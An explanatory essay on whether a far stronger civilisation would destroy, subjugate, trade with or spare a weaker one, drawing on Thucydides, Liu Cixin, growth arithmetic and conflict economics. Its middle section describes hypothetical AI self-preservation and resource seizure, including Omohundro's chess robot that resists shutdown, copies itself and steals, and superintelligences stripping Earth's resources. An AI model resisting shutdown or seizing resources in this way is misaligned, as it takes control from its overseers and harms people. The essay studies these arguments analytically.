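# Would a far more powerful civilisation destroy or subjugate a weaker one?

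## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Writers have long expected a far stronger society to destroy a weaker one or force it into obedience when the two meet, mainly because the strong will want what the weak have and fear what the weak may become. Most of the recent debate is about civilisations on different planets, but the best-known early statement of the argument is about a small Greek island.

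In 416 BC, during its long war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, an island of Spartan colonists that had stayed neutral until Athenian raids made it hostile. The historian Thucydides, who was in exile and did not hear the talks, wrote them up as a dialogue. His Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice. In Richard Crawley's translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), they remind the Melians that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They offer to let Melos keep its land if it becomes an ally and pays tribute, and threaten to destroy it if it refuses.

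The Athenian envoys argue from self-interest. Ruling Melos would make their empire larger and safer. They fear their existing subjects, not Melos itself, because those subjects might see a free Melos, conclude that Athens is weak, and rebel. The Melians also appeal to Athens's interest. They argue that attacking a neutral will turn every other neutral into an enemy, and that Athens may itself fall one day and need the fair treatment it now denies to others. They also trust the gods and Sparta to help them. The Athenians reply that both gods and men rule wherever they can, that anyone with their power would do the same, and that Sparta will not risk crossing a sea that Athens controls.

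Melos refused the offer and surrendered the next winter after a siege. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists on the island. In 405 BC, with Athens losing the war, the Spartan general Lysander expelled the colonists and brought the surviving Melians home.

### From Mars to the Dark Forest

H. G. Wells applied the argument to beings from another planet and gave the stronger side a material reason to attack. In *The Eve of the War*, the opening chapter of his novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Mars is cooling and its oceans have shrunk to cover only a third of its surface. The Martians see that Earth is warmer and greener, and invading it is their only escape from extinction. They regard humans roughly as humans regard monkeys and lemurs. Wells asks readers, before they judge the Martians, to remember what European settlers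 did to the Tasmanians.

In *The Third Chimpanzee*, the geographer Jared Diamond (1992) wrote that he expected advanced extraterrestrials to treat us as humans have treated technically weaker species and peoples. Humans have shot and caged common and pygmy chimpanzees, both very intelligent species, infected them with viruses for medical research and taken over their habitat. Explorers regularly treated technically weaker humans in similar ways. Diamond therefore condemned the astronomers who had used the Arecibo radio telescope to broadcast a description of Earth's location and inhabitants, an early case of what researchers now call messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI). He called the broadcast "suicidal folly" and compared it to the conduct of the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who told his Spanish captors about the wealth of his capital and gave them guides for the journey.

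The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the same warning more mildly in *Life in the Universe* (1996), saying that a meeting with a more advanced civilisation "might be a bit like the original inhabitants of America meeting Columbus". He added a motive in a 2010 television series, quoted by the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams, in which he pictured nomads in massive ships who have used up their home planet's resources and colonise whatever worlds they can reach. In *Why Do We Fear Aliens?*, Klaes (2010) traced that picture back to Wells's Martians.

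Scientists who responded to Hawking disagreed about how much we can infer about aliens from human behaviour. *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning* (Khan, 2010) reported the biologist Blair Csuti's view that evolution anywhere would favour beings who put their own interests first. The physicist GianCarlo Ghirardi replied that if aliens resemble humans at all, their ethics should have developed along with their science.

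The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin tried to derive the danger from general principles in *The Dark Forest*, a novel first published in 2008. In its prologue (Liu, 2015), an astrophysicist suggests that a young sociologist establish a "cosmic sociology". She explains that the stars are so far apart that the internal complications of each civilisation can't be seen, so each can be treated as a point. Her two axioms are that survival is the primary need of civilisation, and that civilisation "continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant". She then names two further ideas, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining them.

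The blogger changkun sets out both ideas in detail in *Dark Forest Theory*. The chain of suspicion starts when one civilisation discovers another and cannot tell whether it is peaceful. Even a peaceful neighbour may attack, because it cannot tell whether the discoverer is peaceful. A neighbour that feels no fear may still suspect that the discoverer fears it, and so expect an attack. Friendly messages do not prove that a civilisation is peaceful, since a hostile one would send the same messages.

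Distance makes all of this worse. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) gives the example of a planet 50 light years away, which is close by galactic standards. Asking a question and receiving the answer would take a century.

The technological explosion is the possibility that a civilisation's abilities multiply in less time than such an exchange takes. Humans have had radio for only about a century. A civilisation that looks harmless when it sends a signal may be dangerous by the time anyone receives it. Liu concludes that the universe is a Dark Forest, in which every civilisation, like an armed hunter, keeps quiet and destroys any other it finds. The two axioms alone do not imply this conclusion, as changkun shows formally, and much depends on the ideas added to them.

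Earlier fiction had already based this argument on fear. A reader of Centauri Dreams summarised the rules of the novel *The Killing Star*: every species puts its own survival before that of another, any species that dominates its planet will be ruthless when necessary, and each will assume the same of the others. The rules include nothing about scarce resources.

### What "far more powerful" means

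In another translation of Thucydides, the Athenians say that the standard of justice "depends on the equality of power to compel" (Thucydides, in *Melian Dialogue*). Power in this sense is a relation between two parties. One side is far more powerful when it can destroy or coerce the other with losses it would readily accept, and the other can neither prevent this nor do comparable harm in return.

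Wealth, age and intelligence matter only as far as they contribute to that gap. A million-year-old civilisation that cannot act beyond its own star is not far more powerful than humanity in this sense. A poor state with one weapon that could ruin a rich one has closed much of the gap between them. The gap may also narrow over time.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons to expect that any extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) in contact with humans would be more technologically advanced than humans. Human technology is so recent that any other existing civilisation has probably had much longer to develop. And a civilisation that can reach Earth or communicate with it across interstellar space can already do something humans cannot. They think humanity would almost certainly lose a fight, so the outcome would depend mainly on what the ETI wanted.

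### The two arguments, premise by premise

The Athenian envoys appealed to gain and security together, and Liu's axioms also combine matter with survival. But the arguments from gain and from security rest on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

Resource logic is the argument that a growing power will take the resources a weaker people lives on because it can use them. It relies on the idea of an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps with almost any final aim. Energy is an example, because a civilisation devoted to prayer and one devoted to conquest would both need it.

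- R1. Matter, energy and land help with almost any aim, so a power will want more of them whatever else it wants.
- R2. The power keeps growing while the total supply stays fixed, so in time it will have a use for what the weaker people lives on.
- R3. The weaker people cannot prevent the taking or make it costly.
- R4. Taking these resources serves the power better than trading for them or finding them elsewhere.
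- R5. Neither the power's own values nor any outsider holds it back.
- Conclusion: the power takes what the weaker people lives on.

Nothing in this argument requires hostility. A power could follow it while feeling nothing at all about the people in the way.

Threat logic is the argument that a powerful civilisation will attack a weaker one because the weaker one may later endanger it. The weaker side has a commitment problem, meaning it cannot bind itself not to use strength it may gain later. Even a sincere promise of peace does not bind the future generations who will hold the weapons.

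- T1. The power puts its own survival above every other aim.
- T2. The weaker people may become able to destroy the power, perhaps before the power could find out.
- T3. The power cannot learn whether the weaker people would do so, and the weaker people cannot commit itself not to.
- T4. An attack now would probably succeed, and would leave the power safer than waiting.
- T5. No witness would punish the attack severely enough to change that calculation. (A witness is a third party, perhaps undetected, that may see the attack and respond to it.)
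- Conclusion: the power attacks while it still has the advantage.

Liu's axioms correspond to T1 and R2. The technological explosion supplies T2, and the chain of suspicion supplies T3. The prologue does not cover T4 or T5. The Melians in effect denied T5 when they warned that other neutral cities would turn against Athens.

The two arguments have different implications for a weaker people trying to save itself. If the stronger power wants resources, a people with nothing worth taking is fairly safe, and one that hands over its wealth may survive. If the stronger power fears a future rival, neither poverty nor generosity helps, because it is worried about what the weaker people could become. It also has a reason to act early, whereas a power that wants resources can wait until it needs them.

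### Prevention, pre-emption and the Hobbesian trap

Threat logic can lead to a preventive strike, which aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, or a pre-emptive strike, which hits a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack. The technological explosion gives a reason for prevention. The chain of suspicion can also give a reason for pre-emption, because each side may expect the other to attack out of fear. Two sides that would both prefer peace but attack for this reason are in a Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

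When one side is far stronger, the argument rests mostly on prevention, because the weaker side cannot do enough harm to make its attack worth pre-empting. That changes if the weaker side gets a weapon that works despite the gap. In Liu's novel, Earth turns back an invasion by threatening to broadcast the position of the invaders' home world to other civilisations that might destroy it.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calls the general form of the underlying decision the strike question. An agent has located another nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither, without being sure who else is there. Published answers conflict. According to Dam, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis applied a two-player game from the Cold War to first contact. War is the risk-dominant outcome of that game, which means attacking is the better reply when the other side is equally likely to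 attack or hold back. Jebari and Asker later argued that finding one neighbour should make a civilisation suspect that many more exist and that something keeps them from attacking each other.

### The possible outcomes

"Destroy or subjugate" covers only part of what could happen after contact. The table lists six outcomes and what each logic implies about them.

| Outcome | What happens to the weaker people | Resource logic | Threat logic |
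|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | It dies out, through killing or the loss of what it needs to live | Likely if it cannot survive without what the power takes | The main prediction |
| Subjugation | It lives under coercion, for its labour, tribute or obedience | Likely if its labour or tribute is worth the cost of control | Possible if control keeps it from growing dangerous |
| Displacement | It loses its land or resources, whether or not anyone means to kill | The main prediction | Possible as a way to keep it weak |
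| Trade | It exchanges goods or knowledge with the power | Only if R4 is false | Only if the power has no reason to fear its growth |
| Neglect | The power leaves it alone | Only if it has nothing the power wants, or taking is not worthwhile | Only if waiting is safer than attacking, or T2 is false |
| Protection | The power shields it, or deliberately refrains from interfering | Only if R5 is false | Only if the power does not see it as a threat, or values it enough to accept the risk |

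These outcomes can occur together. Athens first demanded that Melos submit to its rule. When Melos refused, Athens killed the men, enslaved everyone else and gave the land to colonists.

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, so a far more powerful civilisation could still have reason to trade with a weaker one. Whether it would protect the weaker one depends more on its values. Baum and colleagues distinguish a selfish civilisation, which pursues only its own interests, from a universalist one, which values the same goods equally wherever they occur. They also describe the zoo hypothesis, on which extraterrestrials already know about Earth and treat it as a kind of wildlife preserve.

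A visitor could also wipe out a people without wanting its land or fearing its future, for example by bringing disease. Two of the scientists in Khan's report expected the danger to come from alien microbes, and one of them, B. G. Sidharth, argued that disease rather than advanced weaponry had destroyed the native civilisations of the Americas. Baum and colleagues therefore distinguish intentional from unintentional harm. They found more ways for contact to go badly than well, but they caution that having more harmful scenarios does not make harm likely.

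## Would an advanced civilisation need what a weaker one has?

Resource logic holds only if a power wants more matter, energy and land whatever its aims are (R1), keeps wanting more as it grows (R2), and does better by taking them from a weaker people than by trading or looking elsewhere (R4). Writers on artificial intelligence have worked hardest on R1. Like people who think about extraterrestrials, they wanted to predict what a powerful agent would do without knowing its aims.

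### Why very different aims call for the same means

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources and use them efficiently. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. It would resist being switched off because it could then play no more games. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and it would steal. Space, time, matter and usable energy would all help it play chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

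The philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so we cannot assume that a very intelligent being will be kind or will have lost interest in wealth. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

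Bostrom thinks a power with no rivals would keep gathering resources after it had enough to run itself comfortably, even without the desire for status that often leads people to gather wealth. Mature technology could turn raw matter into almost anything, including additional lives, backup systems and defences, and these could easily use up more than one planet. Getting more would also become easier. A civilisation that can build one self-copying spacecraft, usually called a von Neumann probe, only has to build the first, and its copies can do the rest. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to guard it, or to compute better ways of running it.

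Bostrom assumes that the territory is uninhabited when he says that expansion takes few resources. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything. He also says that nobody yet understands how the reasoning changes for an agent that suspects other powerful agents exist.

Lane applied the argument to extraterrestrials in *Self-Preservation and Information*. He argues that we can know nothing about an alien civilisation's ultimate goals, but that it will need to survive and gather resources whatever those goals are. He disagrees with Bostrom about which resources it would want.

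Others doubt how much anyone can predict in this way. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would be more likely to make choices that leave less to chance and to keep its present desires, but he put the odds of it gathering resources at no better than even. That estimate depends partly on the choices he gives the agent. Resources are valuable because of what they allow later, so a model of a single choice cannot capture much of their value. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much.

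I would put the weak point of R1 as follows.

 Resources can be useful for almost any aim without being worth every price, and an inhabited planet may cost more than an empty one.

### When an agent takes and when it leaves alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model that makes this trade-off exact. Their universe consists of *n* separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent takes an action in each region. An action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones, and the agent can spend in one region what it gained in another. When it stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

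U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows the feasible plan with the highest total score. Suppose a weaker people lives in region *h*. The agent is indifferent to *h* if it gives every state of *h* the same score, whether the people there are thriving or dead. It then acts in *h* only to raise the scores of other regions.

The model also uses the idea of a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they take energy to make but later generate more than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about cheap lunches.

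- **Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to *h*, and a cheap lunch there does not compete for resources with its best plan, then at least one best plan takes the lunch. Leaving *h* alone might be equally good.
- **Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions without anything from *h*. If it is indifferent to *h*, and a cheap lunch there would pay for a plan that scores more than *u* elsewhere, then every best plan takes resources from *h*.
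- **Theorem 3.** Now let the agent care about *h*, and let Δ be the difference between its scores for the best and worst states of *h*. Every best plan still takes resources from *h* if they would raise the score elsewhere above *u* + Δ.

Suppose the agent can score 100 in the other regions without the resources of *h* and 103 with them. It takes them if the fate of *h* is worth at most 2 points to it, but may not if that fate is worth 5. An agent might therefore leave a people alone because taking their resources uses up more than it yields, because it has no use for what it would gain, or because it values the present state of their region more than the gain.

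The theorems prove only that the agent takes something, which could be as little as one mine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show an agent stripping a region. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it values 1s in some regions more than in others.

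If the agent does not value the 1s in *h*, and the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, it burns all the bits in *h* or all but one. Suppose a plan left two bits of *h* unburned. If a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could have done better by burning one of the two and using the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained, the agent must have burned some bit elsewhere, and it could have done better by saving that bit and burning *h* instead.

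An agent that cares about *h* may still fail to save it. If the people of *h* depend on the pattern 0110, an agent that puts *h* above everything else and has energy to spare will change that pattern to 1111. An agent that valued the pattern itself would protect it, but the Bit Universe contains no such agents.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics is easy and that the results will seem trivial to anyone who already accepts Omohundro's argument. Their agent also has the unusual advantages of knowing the result of every plan and acting in all regions at once, so attending to one region never means neglecting another unless the modeller counts attention as a resource. Other powerful agents are part of the environment in the model, and the agent can already predict their reactions. The theorems are mainly useful for identifying what we would need to know about a real civilisation: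 how much it would gain on net by taking a weaker civilisation's resources, what use it has for them, and how much it values the people there.

### How far growth can go

R2 is meant to guarantee that a power will eventually have a use for whatever it can take. Compound growth makes this look plausible. Humans use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of energy, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. At 1 per cent growth a year, the number of years *t* needed to reach the Sun's whole output is

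t = ln(1.9 × 10¹³) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 3,070

The table also gives the results for two faster rates and for the nearer target of using as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

| Annual growth | Years to match the sunlight reaching Earth | Years to match the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 910 | about 3,070 |
| 2% | about 460 | about 1,540 |
| 2.6% | about 350 | about 1,190 |

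These figures agree with *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024), which gives the year 2482 for the nearer target at 2 per cent growth and 2377 at 2.6 per cent.

A civilisation that stayed on its planet would have to stop growing much sooner than the right-hand column suggests, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that continued exponential growth typically drives a technological species to extinction within about 1,000 years. To survive, the species must cut its growth to about zero or find a way round the limit, such as by blocking some of the light from its star.

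*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that humanity's energy supply had doubled in 30 years, and at that rate would match all the sunlight falling on Earth in about 400 years. If that energy came from sources other than sunlight, the planet would warm by around 50 degrees Celsius. The paper treats this as a limit on energy use on a planet, not on a civilisation's total use, since a species that moves into space has far more room to shed heat.

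Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, notes that known physics seems to set only two hard limits on a civilisation that can travel between stars, which are light speed and the total energy within reach. Because light speed caps how fast a civilisation can expand, its territory can grow no faster than the cube of time, and exponentially growing demand will eventually outpace it.

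Steadily growing energy demand would quickly exceed the supply from new stars. Near the Sun there is roughly one star in every 250 cubic light years. Suppose a civilisation has just begun to use all the output of its own star, and its frontier then spreads at the speed of light. Suppose also that every star it reaches is as bright as the Sun, although most are much dimmer. If its demand grows by 1 per cent a year, it will overtake the output of all the stars behind the frontier after about 1,900 years. Getting a million times as much energy from each star would delay this by only about 1,500 years.

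So steady exponential growth must end, but this arithmetic does not show at what level. A civilisation that grows until physics stops it will by then be using everything within reach, including whatever a weaker people lives on. But a civilisation may never need resources beyond its home planet if it learns to limit its growth there.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) proposes that rapid growth may be unsustainable even across a galaxy, so that civilisations which try it collapse. Baum and colleagues infer that any long-lived civilisation humans meet has probably learned to manage its resources and may not need Earth's. They make an exception for a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which grows as fast as it sustainably can and could last a very long time while still being willing to destroy humanity.

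### Abundant resources elsewhere

Even a growing power has little reason to start with an inhabited planet. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) describes an argument by Janne Korhonen, then an economics graduate student in Finland, that the gas giants and the asteroid belt hold huge stores of material that nobody would defend. Earth has the most varied minerals in the solar system because of its life and water, but the fuel needed to get here from another star would be worth more than those minerals. Only a species that needed those particular minerals, or needed to eat creatures like us, would have a reason to come.

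This argument works well against raiders who want to carry raw materials home. It is weaker against settlers, who would use the materials where they found them, and against Bostrom's self-copying probes, which refuel as they go. Lane replies that a home civilisation would have no reason to pay for colonies that sent nothing back, but this objection would matter less if the civilisation only had to pay for one probe.

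The physicist Frank Tipler has gone further than Korhonen and argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, although asteroids may well be a better source than Earth, a power able to take both will compare taking both with taking the asteroids alone. It will spare Earth only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. They doubt that it would, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries, on average, some 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

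In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere. This is a shell of collectors that catches all of the Sun's light. To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a gap that lets through about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a particular stranger, but he would have to want to, and being rich gives him no reason to.

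Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 170,000 terawatts, nearly 9,000 times what humans use now. But a power that already had the rest of the Sun's output, and grew by 1 per cent a year, would gain that much from growth in about a second and a half. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on far less, about 800 gigawatts in total. Abundance would therefore let such a power spare the weak at little loss to itself, but wouldn't give it a reason to. Slight concern for the weak might be enough, and the weak might offer something in trade, but a large solar system doesn't guarantee either.

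Abundance protects a weaker people even less when they depend on the most attractive uninhabited object. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. A power could avoid every inhabited world and still freeze Earth by collecting the sunlight before it gets there. In this report's terms, that would be displacement ending in elimination.

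Abundant resources give the weaker civilisation time, because a power that takes the easiest resources first will reach an inhabited planet late. How much time depends on how fast the power's energy use grows. At 1 per cent a year, a civilisation using a thousandth of its star's output would be using all of it in about 700 years.

### Whether a civilisation must keep growing

All of this assumes a civilisation that always has a use for more resources, but ordinary material needs would not require it to expand very far. If ten billion people each used 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times what an average American uses now, they would need less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* argues that humanity could settle at a comfortable population whose energy use is well below the total sunlight Earth receives, and that extraterrestrials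 may likewise never have to expand to live.

Lane expects advanced civilisations to need less as they improve. Miniaturisation, lighter materials, virtual reality and better computing would cut their energy use, while recycling and mining around their own star would supply their materials. He also expects stable populations, because longer-lived animals tend to reproduce more slowly. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017), argued that immortals would have to limit their numbers more strictly than mortals do.

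However, greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce a civilisation's demand for resources. A civilisation that learns to run a mind on half the energy can halve its consumption or run twice as many minds. Which it does depends on whether its aims are satiable or unbounded. A finite amount of resources would fully satisfy a satiable aim, such as feeding a stable population, while more is always better for an unbounded one, such as creating as many happy lives as possible.

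Bostrom argues that even an aim that seems possible to satisfy can lead to endless acquisition. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using more resources to recheck the count in case it made a mistake. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent carries on as long as it has nothing better to do. Bostrom adds the condition that the agent loses nothing it values by acquiring the extra resources. When another check has almost no benefit, a very small loss is enough to stop the agent. A nearly satisfied power might therefore take an unclaimed asteroid to double-check its work but not think a war worthwhile.

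Yudkowsky gives other reasons to doubt that a powerful agent would stay easygoing, though they don't show how often restraint would fail. A lazy agent might find that building a helper that isn't lazy takes the least effort. If an agent has many different desires, a single one that always benefits from a little more energy is enough to keep it seeking more. And we learn little from people who seem content with a modest life, because nobody has ever offered them the universe.

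The more serious difficulty is that a civilisation's members may disagree. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for treating a species as if it had a single culture. Before the 15th century most Europeans had little wish to cross the Atlantic, but small groups of them still did so twice. Once colonies lie many light years apart, no central government can hold them to a shared policy of restraint. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, adds that natural selection may favour civilisations that expand. He quotes James Miller and D. Felton's argument for a motive that owes as much to fear as to need: even a peaceful species might claim its neighbourhood to stop a hostile one from taking the resources.

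Civilisations that are content at home never travel to another solar system, so visitors would come disproportionately from those that expand. A civilisation discovered through its radio signals could just as well be one that stays at home. Baum and colleagues' hopeful inference about long-lived societies therefore applies better to contact by radio than to contact by visit.

Expansion need not come from growth. Scharf (2019), in *Galactic Extremism*, points out that Genghis Khan, the Romans, the Russians and the British seem to have built their empires because they wanted more wealth and power, not because they had run out of room or resources at home. He suggests that a species might spread between stars because its survival is threatened, or because some of its members are ruthless or devoted to a cause. A civilisation could therefore endanger its neighbours long before it came near any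 physical limit, and evidence that its population was stable would do little to show that it was safe.

### What only a weaker people can supply

The abundance objection has some force because matter and energy are much the same everywhere. Lane argues that an advanced civilisation would want information instead. Information takes few resources to send between stars, and each planet's geology, living things and cultures would produce some that exists nowhere else. His example is George de Mestral, who invented Velcro after burdock seeds stuck to his socks and coat. On a planet without hooked seeds, the idea might never occur to anyone.

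A civilisation that wanted information from a weaker one would have good reason to keep it alive, because a living society would go on producing more. It could also copy a genome or a library without depriving anyone of it. Lane compares this to Jane Goodall's 60-year study of chimpanzees, and suggests that a study lasting two thousand years might seem short to a very old civilisation. He thinks the observers would hide, partly because contact would change the culture they had come to study and make what it produced less distinctive. But he argues that they would destroy the weaker civilisation once its technology had advanced far enough to make it dangerous.

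## When does it pay to kill, enslave, trade or leave alone?

Lane's observers would keep a weaker society alive because only a living society can supply what they want. But a power that wants land, labour or metals could kill or expel the people who have them, force them to work or pay, trade with them, or stay away. Economists have studied much the same choice among humans, using models in which people can make a living by producing things or by taking what others have produced.

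### What fighting is worth

A contest model starts with a formula that turns each side's spending on arms into its chance of winning, or into the share of the prize it ends up with. In a common version only the ratio of the two efforts matters. If the strong side spends F and the weak side spends f, the strong side's share is

p = Fᵐ ÷ (Fᵐ + fᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive fighting is. A side with twice the arms of its opponent gets two thirds of the prize when *m* is 1 and sixteen seventeenths when *m* is 4.

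The stronger side does not always extend its lead in such contests. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Suppose two sides have 100 units of resources between them. Each divides its own between arms and production, and everything produced goes into a pool that they split by the formula, with *m* at 1. If one side starts with 60 and the other with 40, each does best by spending 25 on arms, and they split the remaining 50 equally. Even a side that starts with 10 against 90 can spend all 10 on arms and end up with about 22 against 47.

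The result depends on fighting being fairly indecisive. With *m* at 4, the same starting positions of 90 and 10 lead to about 66 and 5, so the rich side's lead grows from nine times to about fourteen. A power that can destroy a weaker people with losses it would readily accept is in this more decisive kind of conflict. Hirshleifer's paradox mostly helps peoples whose weapons can still affect the outcome.

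The ratio formula also implies that a side spending nothing on arms loses everything, so the model never settles into peace or surrender. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares it with a formula based on the difference between the two sides' spending on arms. Under that formula an unarmed side can keep something, so it becomes possible for one side to submit or for both to stay unarmed.

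Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that two parties with no law above them can avoid conflict even in a single encounter, but that one may still dominate the other. In this model, other things being equal, the side whose resources are more productive has less power, because it gives up more by turning them into weapons.

The same point holds for bargains struck to avoid a war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, gives a simple case of conflict between humans and AI systems, in which war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, so by settling they can share the 20 per cent that war would destroy. But if the strong side would win 99 times in 100 and war would destroy only 1 per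 cent, the strong side expects about 98 per cent from fighting and the weak side about 1. Both can still gain by settling, but the weak side can't expect more than about 2 per cent, and it may not be able to live on that.

### Seizure, tribute and trade compared

A numerical example shows how the best choice changes as the gap widens. Suppose a weaker people produces 100 units a year and needs 40 to stay alive. The strong side has *g* units of arms for each unit the weak side has. Its chance of winning a war is g ÷ (g + 1), the formula above with *m* = 1. The strong side can choose among three policies.

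- **Trade** brings it 15 a year.
- **Tribute** brings it 55 a year. The people can spare 60, and collecting it costs 5.
- **Seizure** means driving the people out and using the land without them. The emptied land is worth L a year to the strong side if it wins. The attack costs the equivalent of 40 ÷ g a year, because a better-armed attacker loses less. The expected gain is therefore L × g ÷ (g + 1) − 40 ÷ g.

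The weaker side will pay tribute only if it believes the stronger side would otherwise attack, so the threat works only when the stronger side would gain more by attacking than by trading.

| Strong side's arms per unit of the weak side's | Trade | Tribute | Seizure if the land is worth 50 | Seizure if the land is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | not available | −15 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 55 | 24 | 47 |
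| 10 | 15 | 55 | 41 | 69 |
| 100 | 15 | 55 | 49 | 79 |

When the two sides are equally armed, trade is best. When one side has three times the arms of the other, it can credibly threaten an attack and does better to collect tribute. Beyond that, the best policy depends on how much the land is worth without its people. If it is worth 50, tribute remains best however strong the stronger side becomes. If it is worth 80, seizing the land becomes better than tribute once the stronger side has a little over four times the arms.

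A wider power gap gives the strong side more options, but it doesn't determine which one benefits it most. That depends on how much the weaker people produce beyond their own needs, compared with what their land would yield without them. If they needed 95 units to live, collecting tribute would use up all they could spare. If their land was also useless to anyone else and they had nothing to sell, the strong side would do best to leave them alone, even though it could conquer them easily. In this example, the strong side would keep trading across a very wide gap only if trade brought in more than the emptied land. Attacking would then leave it worse off than trading, so the weak side could safely refuse to pay tribute.

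### When labour is worth coercing

The strong have often kept the weak alive to work for them, but the need for labour alone does not explain slavery, because employers can also hire workers. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969, published 1970) revived an older hypothesis about when forced labour is more profitable than hired labour. If good land is plentiful, anyone can start a farm, so a landowner must offer a worker at least what he could earn on his own, which leaves nothing for the landowner. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can exist together, but never all three.

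His main case was Russia. Between 1492 and 1595 Moscow spent about 50 years at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and it needed far more soldiers than its taxes could support. The government gave the soldiers land instead of wages, but the land was worth little without peasants to work it. After the conquest of the Volga region began in 1552, many peasants left for better soil there, and landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and peasants who had been free before 1550 were serfs a century later.

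Domar also explained why an owner might keep slaves even when free workers produce more. Suppose a free worker produces 12 units and costs 8 in wages, while a slave produces 9 and costs 3 to feed. The owner makes 4 from the free worker and 6 from the slave. If the population then grows until wages fall to 3, the owner makes 9 from the free worker, and hiring becomes more profitable than owning slaves. Domar wrote that the slaves "become free provided they stay poor", because slavery would become more profitable again if wages rose far enough.

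Domar admitted a large gap in the argument. Free land produces serfs only if a government is willing to tie peasants to the land. Otherwise it produces independent farmers. The hypothesis also fits badly with England after the Black Death, which killed much of Europe's population in the 14th century. Labour became scarce, but serfdom did not return. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* treats the decline of serfdom after the plague as the standard objection to Domar.

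*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) explains how a scarcity of labour can either increase or reduce coercion. In its model, an employer can spend money on force of any kind to make a worker accept worse terms. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which makes it more worthwhile to force them to work. But it also gives workers better alternatives, which makes coercion less worthwhile. Scarcity increases coercion only if its effect on prices is larger than its effect on those alternatives. In England after the Black Death, the effect on workers' alternatives may have been larger.

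In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested the theory using 1757 data on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia. Lords used more coercion where there was more land per worker, as Domar expected, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. All these villages belonged to one serf society, so the result is better evidence of how much lords coerced people who were already unfree than of why some societies had serfdom and others did not.

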